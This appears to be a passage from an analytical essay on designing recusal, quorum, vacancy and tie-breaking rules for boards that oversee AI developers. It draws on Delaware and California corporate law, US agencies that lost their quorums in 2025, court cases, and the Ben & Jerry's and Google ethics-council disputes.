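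A fixed vote total encourages conflict claims against members who favour removal. If removal takes six of nine votes and exactly six members want to remove an overseer who is selling secrets, that overseer can stay by getting one of the six recused.

ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has used both methods. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2011) let three-quarters of the directors remove a colleague, who could not vote and did not count towards the total. ICANN later changed the rule to three-quarters "of all Directors". With all 16 seats filled, removal takes 12 votes under either rule. With one seat empty, it takes 11 under the old rule and 12 under the new one.

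Both versions also require a separate vote on each director. Without that rule, a faction of five on a nine-member board could move to remove two opponents at once. If both opponents had to abstain and were not counted in the total, the five would have the two-thirds majority needed to remove them.

### The target and the accuser

The argument for barring overseers from voting on their own removal is that nobody should judge their own case. If removal must be unanimous, the rule has to exclude the overseer in question from those who must agree, or they could block their own removal by objecting. Under other thresholds, a drafter can bar the overseer from voting but still count them in the total used to calculate the threshold, and let them answer the charges before the vote.

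It is harder to decide whether the accuser should vote. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that nobody may be both accuser and adjudicator in the same case, according to Nolo's *Can a Judge Who Once Prosecuted the Defendant's Case Preside Over It?* The ruling concerned a chief justice who had taken part in a critical decision about the defendant while working as a prosecutor.

Bodies that discipline their own members often let the same person bring a complaint and help investigate it. In 2023 Kimberly Moore, the chief judge of the federal appeals court that hears patent cases, opened a complaint against a colleague, Pauline Newman, and then sat on the committee that investigated it.

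On a small board, barring the accuser from voting can decide the result. Ilya Sutskever wrote the memo against Sam Altman in 2023 and then cast one of the four votes to remove him. If Sutskever had been barred from voting but still counted towards the total, the other three directors would have been one vote short. If he had not been counted, three votes out of five would have been enough.

If accusers had to abstain, an honest overseer who reported misconduct would lose their vote, and a faction could avoid the rule by asking an employee to make the complaint. A narrower rule would let the accuser vote but not investigate the charges or chair the meeting.

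### Which ties disqualify a member

A drafter can adapt Delaware's general definition of a disinterested director. Under section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest is material if it brings the director a benefit, including avoiding a loss, that the company or its stockholders do not generally share and that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A familial, financial, professional or other relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to have the same effect.

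In a removal vote, this definition would cover a chief executive with a board seat who faces dismissal, because removing an overseer who supports the dismissal could save the chief executive's job. It could also cover a member who works for the chief executive, or an investor who would lose money if the overseer facing removal delayed a product.

Section 144 provides that being nominated or elected by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence of a conflict. A recusal rule based on that standard would not automatically exclude directors whom the chief executive put on the board, even if they are the chief executive's allies. The standard makes sense on a board where every director owes the seat to someone, because otherwise a single dispute could disqualify most of the members.

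If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, the law also presumes that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. Only "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship can overturn the presumption. It applies even to a director whom an interested person named to the board (Skadden, *New Day, New Rules*, 2026).

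Financial ties are easier to check than loyalty, but a rule that covers every financial tie can disqualify people over trivial amounts. In a large antitrust case about cement, a federal judge had to withdraw because his spouse had an interest of less than $30 in the outcome. Bloom argues in *Judicial Bias and Financial Interest as Grounds for Disqualification of Federal Judges* that courts are too rigid about trivial financial interests and take too narrow a view of bias. On the board of an AI developer, a ban on any financial interest could disqualify a member whose pension fund owns a few of the company's shares. Setting a minimum value for disqualifying interests would avoid this.

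### How Delaware and California count conflicted directors

Both states have rules for deals between a corporation and its directors, such as a loan or a lease. The rules do not require anyone to abstain from a removal vote, so a drafter who wants recusal has to write it into the bylaws. But the rules offer two models for counting.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) rewrote section 144 in March 2025. The new text protects a deal with a director from most lawsuits if a majority of the disinterested directors then serving approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that the state's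 Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), a casebook note, treats the section as a safe harbor, meaning companies can also defend a deal in other ways.

Under California's section 5233, reproduced in FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 5233*, a majority of all the directors in office must approve a charity's deal, without counting the votes of directors who have a material financial interest in it. Those directors still count toward the total, so excluding their votes doesn't lower the number needed for approval. The deal must also be fair to the charity.

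| Conflicted directors on a board of nine | Votes needed in Delaware | Votes needed in California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | As few as 2, on a committee | The board cannot approve the deal |

In the last case, a California charity can ask the attorney general or a court to approve the deal. Delaware's method lets a company act even when many directors have conflicts of interest, which is useful for an ordinary contract. In a removal vote, it would let a small group expel a colleague, so California's method is the better model.

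The California rule may also apply to some charities formed elsewhere. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*, California's attorney general maintains that out-of-state nonprofits doing business there must follow the state's self-dealing rules.

### Conflict claims as a weapon

If a simple majority decides who is conflicted, it can get around a two-thirds removal threshold. On a nine-member board where recused members drop out of the total, removal takes six of the remaining eight votes once the target is recused. A faction of five can then vote that one of the target's allies also has a conflict, which leaves seven voting members and lowers the requirement to five.

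Claims of a conflict of interest are easy to make in AI, because people who know enough to oversee a developer have often worked for a rival, advised a government or taken a grant from a donor with strong views. A faction could present any of these ties as a conflict and ignore similar ones among its own members.

An overseer who sues colleagues is especially vulnerable to being made to abstain, because the opposing faction can argue that anyone suing them is biased. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Guerrero held for the California Supreme Court that a charity's director can continue a suit against fellow directors after losing the seat, but the ruling does not give the director a vote.

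A disclosure rule can limit surprise claims that a board member has a conflict of interest. ICANN requires each director to declare relevant business and other affiliations at least once a year. A board could go further and refuse to hear a conflict claim about a tie that everyone had known about for months before the removal motion. Otherwise, a faction could hold back its objection to a minor tie until it needed to exclude someone from the vote.

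### Who rules on a challenge

Judges face the same problem. In the United States, a judge who is asked by a party to withdraw often decides the request personally. A paper by the American Bar Association cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who in 2004 refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney. Letting judges decide for themselves stops a majority from excluding a dissenter, but it also lets a biased judge stay on the case.

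A voter's colleagues can instead decide whether that voter must abstain. A South Korean judge facing removal by impeachment asked the Constitutional Court to disqualify one of its own justices, according to Asia Business Daily. The constitution, in a translation published by the Asia Pacific Forum, requires six justices to agree to an impeachment. There are nine justices and no substitutes, so an accused official could escape removal by getting four of them disqualified. The law therefore limits how many justices a party can challenge in one case.

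A third option is to move the decision to another person or body. The U.S. Courts' *Rules for Judicial-Conduct and Judicial-Disability Proceedings*, which govern complaints against federal judges, provide for a substitute when the chief judge is disqualified and allow a case to be transferred to another judicial council.

An outside adjudicator is the safest choice for an overseeing body, because both the faction seeking removal and its target have an interest in who must abstain. A retired judge could rule on written statements within a week. The bylaws should name the adjudicator, or an independent organisation that will choose one, before any dispute begins. If the board's majority could hire and dismiss the adjudicator at will, the faction could indirectly decide the challenge.

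Delaware has a partial precedent in section 145(d), which governs whether a company may cover the legal costs of a director who has been sued. The directors who are not parties to the case can decide. If every director is a party, the decision can go to independent lawyers, who must give a written opinion, or to the stockholders.

### Alternates and the rule of necessity

An alternate is a substitute who votes in place of a recused member. Alternates let a board exclude people with real conflicts without changing either the total or the number of voters. South Korea's justice ministry uses substitutes on the committee that disciplines prosecutors.

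Delaware law lets a board name alternate committee members, who must be directors. The bylaws may also let the remaining members of a committee unanimously choose a replacement when a member is absent or disqualified. On a safety committee, this could let a faction replace a critic with an ally for the meeting. The appointing body should therefore choose the alternates in advance and fix the order in which they serve.

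Courts can apply the rule of necessity, which allows conflicted judges to decide a case that nobody else can hear. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes the maxim "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified."

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges had sued over laws that cancelled or delayed their pay rises in four consecutive years. Every federal judge had an interest in the result, so the justices held that they had a duty to decide the case, and ruled for the judges on two of the four years. The rule of necessity was a last resort because, as the Court explained, another judge can normally take over a case, and the Supreme Court can continue if six eligible justices remain.

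Some judges have thought it better for nobody to decide. *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes* (2026) quotes an 1863 letter in which Chief Justice Roger Taney objected to a tax that affected judges' pay, and records his view that the judges could not properly rule on it because all of them had an interest in the question.

The rule also makes it harder to disqualify every member of a body. In an order published by Leagle, a chief justice relied on it to reject a defendant's request to exclude all seven members of a court.

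The argument for necessity is weaker in a removal vote than in a lawsuit, where someone may lose a legal right if no judge can hear the case. If no overseer can vote on a removal, the target keeps their seat, but a court may still be able to remove them for serious misconduct.

Taken literally, the rule would also produce strange results on a nine-member board. If eight members are conflicted, the ninth decides alone, but if all nine are conflicted, all nine may vote. The bylaws could avoid this by applying the rule whenever fewer than five unconflicted members remain and no alternates are available. Everyone except the target would then vote, with the total still fixed at nine.

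### People who sit on both boards

Recusal is hardest to apply when the same people sit on both the overseeing board and the board it oversees, as nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors did after the 2025 restructuring. Suppose seven of a nonprofit's nine directors also sit on the board of its company. One of the other two wants to stop a model that the company's board has approved, and a colleague proposes removing that director.

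If the seven dual directors and the target all abstain, only one person is left to vote. That person can remove the target without anyone else's vote if the threshold is calculated without the abstaining members, but one vote is too few to remove anyone if they are counted. If the seven may vote, the people who approved the model can remove the person trying to stop it.

Under California's *Corporations Code section 5234*, as published by Public.Law, shared directors do not invalidate a contract between organisations if the board knows the relevant facts and approves the contract in good faith, with enough votes even without theirs. The contract can also stand if it is just and reasonable. A removal has no comparable test of fairness, so a similar rule for removals would leave a board with seven shared directors unable to act.

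One compromise is to count the votes twice. A removal would still take six of the nine directors, but it would also take a majority of the directors who have no role at the company, not counting the target. In the example, the only other outside director could block the removal but could not remove anyone alone. If only three directors sat on both boards, removing one of the six outsiders would take votes from at least three of the other five.

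A better solution is to limit the number of dual directors when setting up the board. For a related conflict, California's *Corporations Code section 5227* (Public.Law) allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be people the charity has paid for other work in the past year, or their close relatives. On a board of nine, the limit is four. A court can order a charity that breaks the rule to add or remove directors.

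The section would need changes to work for AI developers. It mentions pay from the charity but not pay from a company the charity controls, so it may not cover the company's chief executive. It also doesn't cover the company's investors or unpaid directors. A drafter could include all of these people and lower the limit, for example to a third of the board.

### Strict and loose recusal rules

The main argument for strict recusal rules is that one biased vote can decide a removal on a small board, and members may not recognise their own bias. Other people have more reason to accept a decision if nobody with a stake in it took part. Strict rules also discourage a chief executive from offering overseers jobs or contracts, because anyone who accepts can no longer help the executive in a removal vote.

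The argument for loose recusal rules is that overseers are harder to replace than judges. A court can usually assign a case to another judge with the same powers, but an overseer may hold a seat to represent a particular view or constituency. Senator Benjamin Wade voted in Andrew Johnson's 1868 impeachment trial even though he would have become president if the Senate had removed Johnson. Several colleagues defended his right to vote by arguing that each state is entitled to two senators. Recusing a director elected by employees would likewise leave the employees without a vote, unless they had also elected an alternate.

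Strict recusal rules reduce the number of eligible voters and may exclude those who know most about the dispute. An opinion should not count as a conflict of interest. Otherwise, an overseer who had publicly opposed releasing a model could not vote on whether to remove a colleague who shared that view.

Whether to use a flexible standard or a fixed list of conflicts depends partly on who applies the rule. Bloom favours flexible standards for judges, under which an appearance of bias could disqualify a judge and the parties could waive disqualification over a financial interest. A flexible standard can cover a close friendship that a list would miss, but it gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it. A board can accept that risk if it has an independent adjudicator. If it rules on its own members' conflicts, it is safer with a short list of ties, such as employment, family and investments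 above a stated amount, even though that list will miss some real bias.

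## Quorum rules and empty seats

Absences, like recusals, can lower the number of votes needed to remove an overseer. Suppose a nine-member board has a quorum of five and bases its voting threshold on the members present. If five attend, a majority takes three votes and two-thirds takes four. A higher quorum makes it harder for so few members to remove an overseer, but it also lets fewer members block a meeting by staying away.

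The table assumes that all nine seats are filled and that only the minimum number of members attend.

| Quorum | Votes for a majority | Votes for two-thirds | Absences that prevent a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

### Legal minimums in Delaware and California

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code sets a board's default quorum at a majority of the "total number of directors". The bylaws can raise the quorum. They can also lower it to as little as one-third of the total, or three on a board of nine, unless the certificate of incorporation forbids this. A nonprofit's certificate can set a quorum below one-third. If a nonprofit's directors act as its voting members when they remove one another, the drafter also has to set a quorum for members' meetings.

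In California, section 5211 of the Corporations Code also sets a charity's default quorum at a majority. The minimum is one-fifth of the authorised number of directors or two directors, whichever is larger, so a board of nine could have a quorum of two. Those two could fill an empty seat with an ally, but they could not expel a colleague without cause, because section 5222 requires a majority of the directors in office for that.

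Both states count authorised seats, including empty ones. In 2016 George Farley, the only director left on the three-seat board of a struggling defence company, issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, ruled for the Delaware Court of Chancery that Farley could not validly do either alone, because the "total number of directors" means the number of seats. Neither the company's lawyers at the time nor the stockholders who sued Farley in 2017 had raised the problem. Laster also held that the court could validate such acts afterwards, so breaking a quorum rule does not always invalidate a decision permanently.

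A private body can instead count members in office, if the law that governs it allows this. The next table compares the two methods on a nine-seat board with a majority quorum and shows the fewest votes that could pass an ordinary decision.

| Members in office | Quorum counting seats | Fewest votes | Quorum counting members in office | Fewest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
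| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Out of reach | None possible | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Out of reach | None possible | 1 | 1 |

If the quorum counts only members in office, a faction can remove its critics, leave their seats empty and carry on with fewer people. A faction that tries this when the quorum counts all seats, including empty ones, eventually loses the power to act, with one large exception.

### Too few to govern but enough to appoint

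Although Farley could not lawfully pay himself, he could have appointed the rest of the board. Delaware law allows a majority of the directors in office to fill vacancies even if they are fewer than a quorum, and a sole remaining director can also fill them. Farley asked several people to join him, but all declined.

Public.law's *Corporations Code section 5224* has a similar default for California charities. Suppose four directors remain on a nine-seat board with a quorum of five. Three of the four can appoint five allies, giving their group eight of the nine votes. If the charity has voting members, they normally fill any seat left empty by a removal, but a self-perpetuating board has no such check.

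The California exception applies only when the number of directors in office is below the quorum. Suppose the quorum is five and five directors remain. If one refuses to attend, the other four cannot hold a valid meeting, even to fill a seat. If that director resigned, the four could meet to fill a seat. A director who wants to paralyse the board is therefore more likely to succeed by staying in office and missing meetings than by resigning.

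### Two members acting for five

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between American employers and workers, has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two of them within days. The four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three, because the statute let two members act as the quorum of such a group. One of the three left on 31 December, and the remaining two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months.

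In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the two remaining members of a three-member group had no authority to act for the board. The board's delegation of power to the group was valid only while the group had three members. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, the board could put a third member in a group for one minute before that member's term expired, and the other two could then act for the board indefinitely.

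The ruling interpreted one statute and does not bind private companies. Delaware law, by contrast, sets the default quorum for a board committee at a majority of the directors "then serving" on it. If a five-seat safety committee lost four members, the fifth could act alone. The bylaws can prevent this by returning a committee's powers to the full board whenever its membership falls below a stated number.

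### The agencies that lost their quorums in 2025

Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, list 15 federal commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. They attribute eight of the losses to removals, three to resignations and three to expired terms. The remaining commission had never had enough members to act.

Several of the commissions have since regained their quorums. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, lost its quorum on 27 January 2025 and regained it on 27 October, as Cullen (2025) reported in *EEOC Gets Back Quorum It Lost After January Firings*. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, lost its quorum in March 2025. A new member restored it that October, and Bloomberg Government's *Restored Federal Worker Board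 to Become Center of Layoff Fights* describes claims that had gone unresolved for months or years. The NLRB regained its quorum in December 2025 after almost a year without one, according to Taft's *Agency Update* (2025).

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, went without a quorum for much longer. It has six seats and needs four members for major decisions. It lost its quorum in April 2025 after two resignations and a dismissal, and another resignation left it with two members. On 7 December 2026, more than 19 months later, the Senate was preparing to vote on two nominees who would restore the quorum (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). By then more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and about a third of them were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties.

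A lower quorum would have kept the FEC working, but both remaining members were Democrats, who could have enforced election law during a midterm campaign without any Republican taking part. A looser rule can even let one member act for a whole board. After President Trump removed all but one board member of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises member-owned banks, the agency maintained that a single member was a quorum. The American Prospect counted it among the agencies without a quorum.

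Congress has tried a compromise for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has five seats. If vacancies leave only two members, those two can act as a quorum for six months. This allows time for appointments without letting two people run the commission indefinitely, but the commission loses its quorum if no one is appointed in that time.

### Who gains from a paralysed body

Bednar and Phillips write that a president may remove commissioners either to replace them with allies or to destroy the quorum, and perhaps the agency with it. The administration removed the board members of three bodies on their list that it planned to eliminate, including the US Institute of Peace. A president can also decline to nominate anyone, as Trump did in his first term with a board that investigates chemical accidents.

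Whether the lack of a quorum helps the people under oversight depends on what happens when the body does not act. Dismissed federal employees needed a decision from the Merit Systems Protection Board before they could go to court. The board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022, which left a backlog of 3,800 cases, and it later lost its quorum again. A federal appeals court refused to let employees bypass the board because the problem was temporary. Eric Pines, a lawyer for federal employees, told Bloomberg Government that before the quorum returned in 2025, "the administration could do what it wanted to do."

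If an AI developer could release a model unless its overseers voted to stop it, its management would gain from vacancies that left the overseers without a quorum. If each release instead needed the overseers' approval, management would want the seats filled quickly. But a few overseers could then halt every release by staying away, including releases that most of their colleagues supported. A narrower rule would suspend only releases above a stated level of risk while the overseers lacked a quorum.

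### Getting enough members to the meeting

Short notice makes absences more likely. Under California's default rules, any two directors can call a special meeting of a charity's board with 48 hours' notice by telephone or email, and the notice need not give the purpose. A faction could pick a day when two critics are travelling. A director who attends waives any complaint about a lack of notice unless they object before the discussion begins.

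For removals, the bylaws could require 14 days' notice, which would give almost everyone time to arrange to attend, at least remotely. Both states count members who join by telephone as present if everyone can hear one another. But longer notice also gives a bad overseer two more weeks in the seat and a chief executive time to pressure wavering members.

A higher quorum for removals helps if the threshold counts only members present. On a board of nine, raising the quorum from five to seven raises the smallest possible two-thirds majority from four votes to five. But if removal requires two-thirds of members in office, at least six members already have to attend and vote for it. A quorum of seven would then make staying away more effective than voting no, since three absentees could block a removal that takes four opposing votes to defeat.

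Basing the vote threshold on all members in office is therefore a better protection than a special quorum. If a drafter wants both, the bylaws can call a second meeting two weeks after one that fails for lack of the special quorum. The second meeting would need only the ordinary quorum, but removal would still require six votes. A boycott could then delay a removal but not prevent it.

California also lets a board continue a meeting that started with a quorum after some directors leave, as long as each decision gets a majority of the required quorum. With a quorum of five, three directors could still act if they all agreed. This stops a minority from ending a meeting by leaving, but an outnumbered overseer who walks out may make it easier for the faction to act.

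A California charity can also require particular directors to be present for a quorum. It could require at least one named director with no ties to the company. If it named the chief executive instead, the chief executive could block any meeting by not attending.

Quorum rules differ on whether recused members count. Delaware lets directors with a conflict of interest count towards the quorum for a deal, even when other directors must approve it. In 2005, the Federal Trade Commission changed its quorum from three of its five members to a majority of those in office and not recused, because its chair's frequent recusals had made three hard to reach. If an overseeing body adopted that rule, a faction could shrink the quorum by claiming conflicts of interest, so it is safer to count recused members who attend.

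### Keeping seats filled

One way to prevent vacancies is to keep members in office until someone replaces them. Directors of Delaware corporations serve under this rule unless they resign or lose a removal vote. The rule is especially useful where appointments need two-thirds of the votes, because an overseer whose term has ended can stay while the two sides look for an acceptable successor. But it also keeps a bad overseer in office if allies can block every candidate. Overseers who stay past their term also have less protection than they had during it, because whoever controls the appointment can end their service at any time by naming a successor.

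A rule that lets members serve past the end of their terms cannot make them stay. One member of the Merit Systems Protection Board could have served for up to a year after his term ended in February 2025, but he retired on the last day of the term. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a Delaware family company whose stockholders could not agree on directors in 1998. All nine incumbents stayed on, which kept the board operating until the five outsiders left the next year. Four siblings remained, and when two of them refused to attend the next stockholders' meeting, the other two asked a court to appoint a custodian.

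A deadline for filling empty board seats puts pressure on the people who fill them only if missing it has a consequence. For example, the bylaws could give the board 60 days to fill a vacancy, after which an outside body would make the choice. Under such a rule, OpenAI's board, which left three seats unfilled in 2023, might have reached a compromise, but it might also have chosen someone in a hurry.

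The outside body needs a deadline too. Every agency that lost its quorum in 2025 depended on outsiders for new members, and presidents and senators often had their own reasons to delay. A faction may also let the deadline pass if it expects the outsiders to favour its candidate. A drafter can reduce both risks by naming a second appointing body as a backup and requiring each body to choose from a list that neither faction controls, but this adds another body that someone could capture.

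The courts offer a weaker fallback. If a Delaware company's remaining directors are less than a majority of the whole board, holders of at least 10% of the voting stock can apply to the Court of Chancery to have the vacant seats filled, according to Fox Rothschild's *dgcl section 223 petitioning the court to fill vacant director positions*. Few investors in a large listed company own that much, and those who do may not want a stronger overseer.

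### Tie-breaking votes

An empty seat often leaves an even number of members, who may then split equally. The simplest rule is that a tied motion fails. This protects an overseer from removal on a tie, but it can also leave the board unable to fill the empty seat. A casting vote prevents this deadlock by letting one person decide ties.

Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation give some directors more votes than others. California gives each director of a charity exactly one vote.

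Suppose a board of nine has five independent overseers and four members loyal to management, including the chief executive. The board fills empty seats by simple majority, and one of the independents resigns.

| Stage | Independents | Management | If a tied motion fails | If the chief executive breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignation | 5 | 4 | Independents have a majority | Independents have a majority |
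| After the resignation | 4 | 4 | Neither side can act alone | Management wins |
| After management fills the seat | 4 | 5 | Management cannot get this far alone | Management has a majority |

The resignation takes one vote from the independents, and the tie-break gives management an extra one. Management can then make this advantage permanent by appointing an ally, or leave the seat empty and keep winning ties. If removal takes only a simple majority and the casting vote counts, management can also expel another independent immediately.

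A two-thirds threshold for removal would stop that expulsion but not the appointment. Without a tie-break, a faction of four can take over only if two opponents leave before either is replaced. With a tie-break, the faction can fill each seat as it empties, so the departures can come years apart.

The bylaws can rule out a casting vote on appointments and removals, or give that vote to someone outside management. Public.law's *Corporations Code section 5225* provides a model for the second option. If an evenly divided board puts a California charity's activities or property at risk, a court can appoint a provisional director, who must be impartial and unrelated to the other directors. Any director or the attorney general can ask for one. The provisional director has a full vote until the deadlock ends, or until the court or a majority of the charity's voting members removes them. Going to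 court takes time, so a body that may have to decide on a model release within days would do better to agree on a neutral tie-breaker in advance.

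## Ways to displace overseers without a removal vote

A strict removal rule protects overseers only if there is no easier way to get rid of them. If removal takes six votes on a nine-member board, a faction of five can't remove anyone, but it may have enough votes to add seats or set a maximum age for members. An owner or government that controls the rules from outside can displace overseers without any board votes.

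| Route | Documented case | Counter-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the body | Argentina's Supreme Court, 1990 | Guarantee the overseers' side a share of any new seats |
| Letting terms lapse | The World Trade Organization's appeals body, 2016–2019 | Use single, non-renewable terms and name a fallback appointing body |
| Changing eligibility | Judges in Hungary and Poland, 2012 and 2018 | Apply new conditions only to people who join later |
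| Amending the rules by a lower vote | Hungary's constitution, 2010 | Make amendment at least as hard as removal |
| Moving the decision elsewhere | Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, 2022 | Require the overseers' consent to transfer what they oversee |
| Cutting money, staff or information | Ben & Jerry's, 2025 | Set the budget by formula and guarantee access to staff and documents |
| Abolishing the body | Google's AI ethics council, 2019 | Create the body in a document the company cannot change alone |

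### New seats and expired terms

In 1990 Argentina's Congress enlarged the Supreme Court from five justices to nine, which gave President Carlos Menem four seats to fill. He needed one more appointment for a majority, and a departure among the original five soon gave him one. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt had asked Congress for up to six extra seats on the US Supreme Court, but the Senate sent his bill back to committee.

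Fixing the number of board seats prevents new directors from outvoting the overseers, but it also stops a growing company from adding directors it needs. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a more flexible rule in Anthropic's charter from before the company went public. The board's size could change only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust consented or elected at least half of any new directors. A trust that elects four of seven directors and at least half of any additions keeps its majority.

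The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats and needs three members to decide a case. Members serve four years and can serve a second term, but any country can block an appointment or reappointment. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to rulings he had joined. From 2017 it blocked every new appointment, and in December 2019 two more terms ended, leaving one member. A single long term would have spared Chang from needing American approval to stay, but it would not have filled the empty seats, so the rules also need a fallback appointing body.

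### Judges forced into early retirement

In 2012 Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which affected about a tenth of them. That November the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the change was unlawful age discrimination because it was too abrupt. By then other judges had filled many of the posts, and some of the judges who had left accepted compensation instead of returning.

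Hungary used a different condition against András Baka, the president of its Supreme Court, who had publicly criticised the retirement plan. Parliament replaced the court with a new one and required its president to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count, and he lost the presidency three and a half years before his term was due to end. In 2016 the European Court ruled that Hungary had violated his rights, but he did not get the post back.

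Poland lowered the retirement age for its Supreme Court from 70 to 65 in April 2018 and applied the change to sitting judges. This affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Judges over the limit could ask Poland's president for permission to stay, but the law set no criteria for the decision and nobody could appeal against a refusal.

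This time the EU court acted before the replacements were established. In October 2018 it ordered Poland to keep the judges in office while the case continued, and Poland changed the law within weeks. The final judgment, in June 2019, was based on judicial independence. Poland said it was only aligning the judges' retirement age with the general one. The court doubted this, partly because the president could choose which judges stayed, and suspected that the aim was to sideline a particular group of them.

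The two rulings suggest that drafters should not apply new eligibility conditions to sitting members, or give anyone discretion to exempt the members they like. California's section 5221 already provides part of this protection, since a charity's board can use a qualification to vacate a seat only if that qualification was in force when the director's current term began.

### Google's ethics council

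On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the whole council, so it never had to decide whether James should stay.

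Google's council could only give advice, so dissolving it removed no check on the company's power. But a company could also dissolve a stronger body that exists only by the company's own decision. A contract with an outside party or a clause in the certificate of incorporation would make the body harder to abolish, but also harder to replace if it were badly chosen.

### The Ben & Jerry's bargain

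When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give a separate board primary responsibility for protecting the company's progressive social mission and the integrity of its brand. According to Fried and Reiter, the board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive, and the other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board.

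The merger agreement allowed Unilever to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the company's charity and the former directors filed, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time on how strong this protection was: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

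For two decades Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory and let the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. The board had pressed for the decision against Unilever's wishes. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued.

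In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him everything needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the Hebrew name. The Ben & Jerry's board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that harmed the brand, but Unilever had made this decision itself instead of leaving it to the chief executive. The board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). In December the board settled for payments to causes it supported and a promise that Unilever would respect its authority, while Zinger kept the business.

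An AI developer could also bypass its overseers by licensing a model to a partner whose releases they cannot stop. Any company in the developer's group should therefore need the overseers' consent to sell, license or transfer a model within their remit.

### Pressure on the chief executive and the money

The independent directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza. They later added a complaint about its treatment of the chief executive, David Stever. According to their brief, Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever within days. The directors say Unilever did not consult them in good faith, as the agreement required. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s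 lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

The directors also allege that the owners restricted managers' contact with the board and altered its minutes. No court has ruled on whether this happened, but the structure made it possible because every employee who could brief the directors ultimately worked for a chief executive whom Unilever appointed.

In June 2025, Unilever cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that received much of the board's annual giving. The foundation had been getting about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees were resisting an audit. The directors say the audit was a pretext and that it found no wrongdoing. A year later, the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, while the new owner said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding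 restored*).

An owner has a legitimate interest in how a charity or an overseeing body spends its money. Rules can allow an independent audit but require payments to continue until the auditor reports.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

On 6 December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within ten days Magnum had introduced new rules that limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years on the board, including years already served. Just Food reported that the limit affected the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors, Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, whom the independent directors had chosen to join the board.

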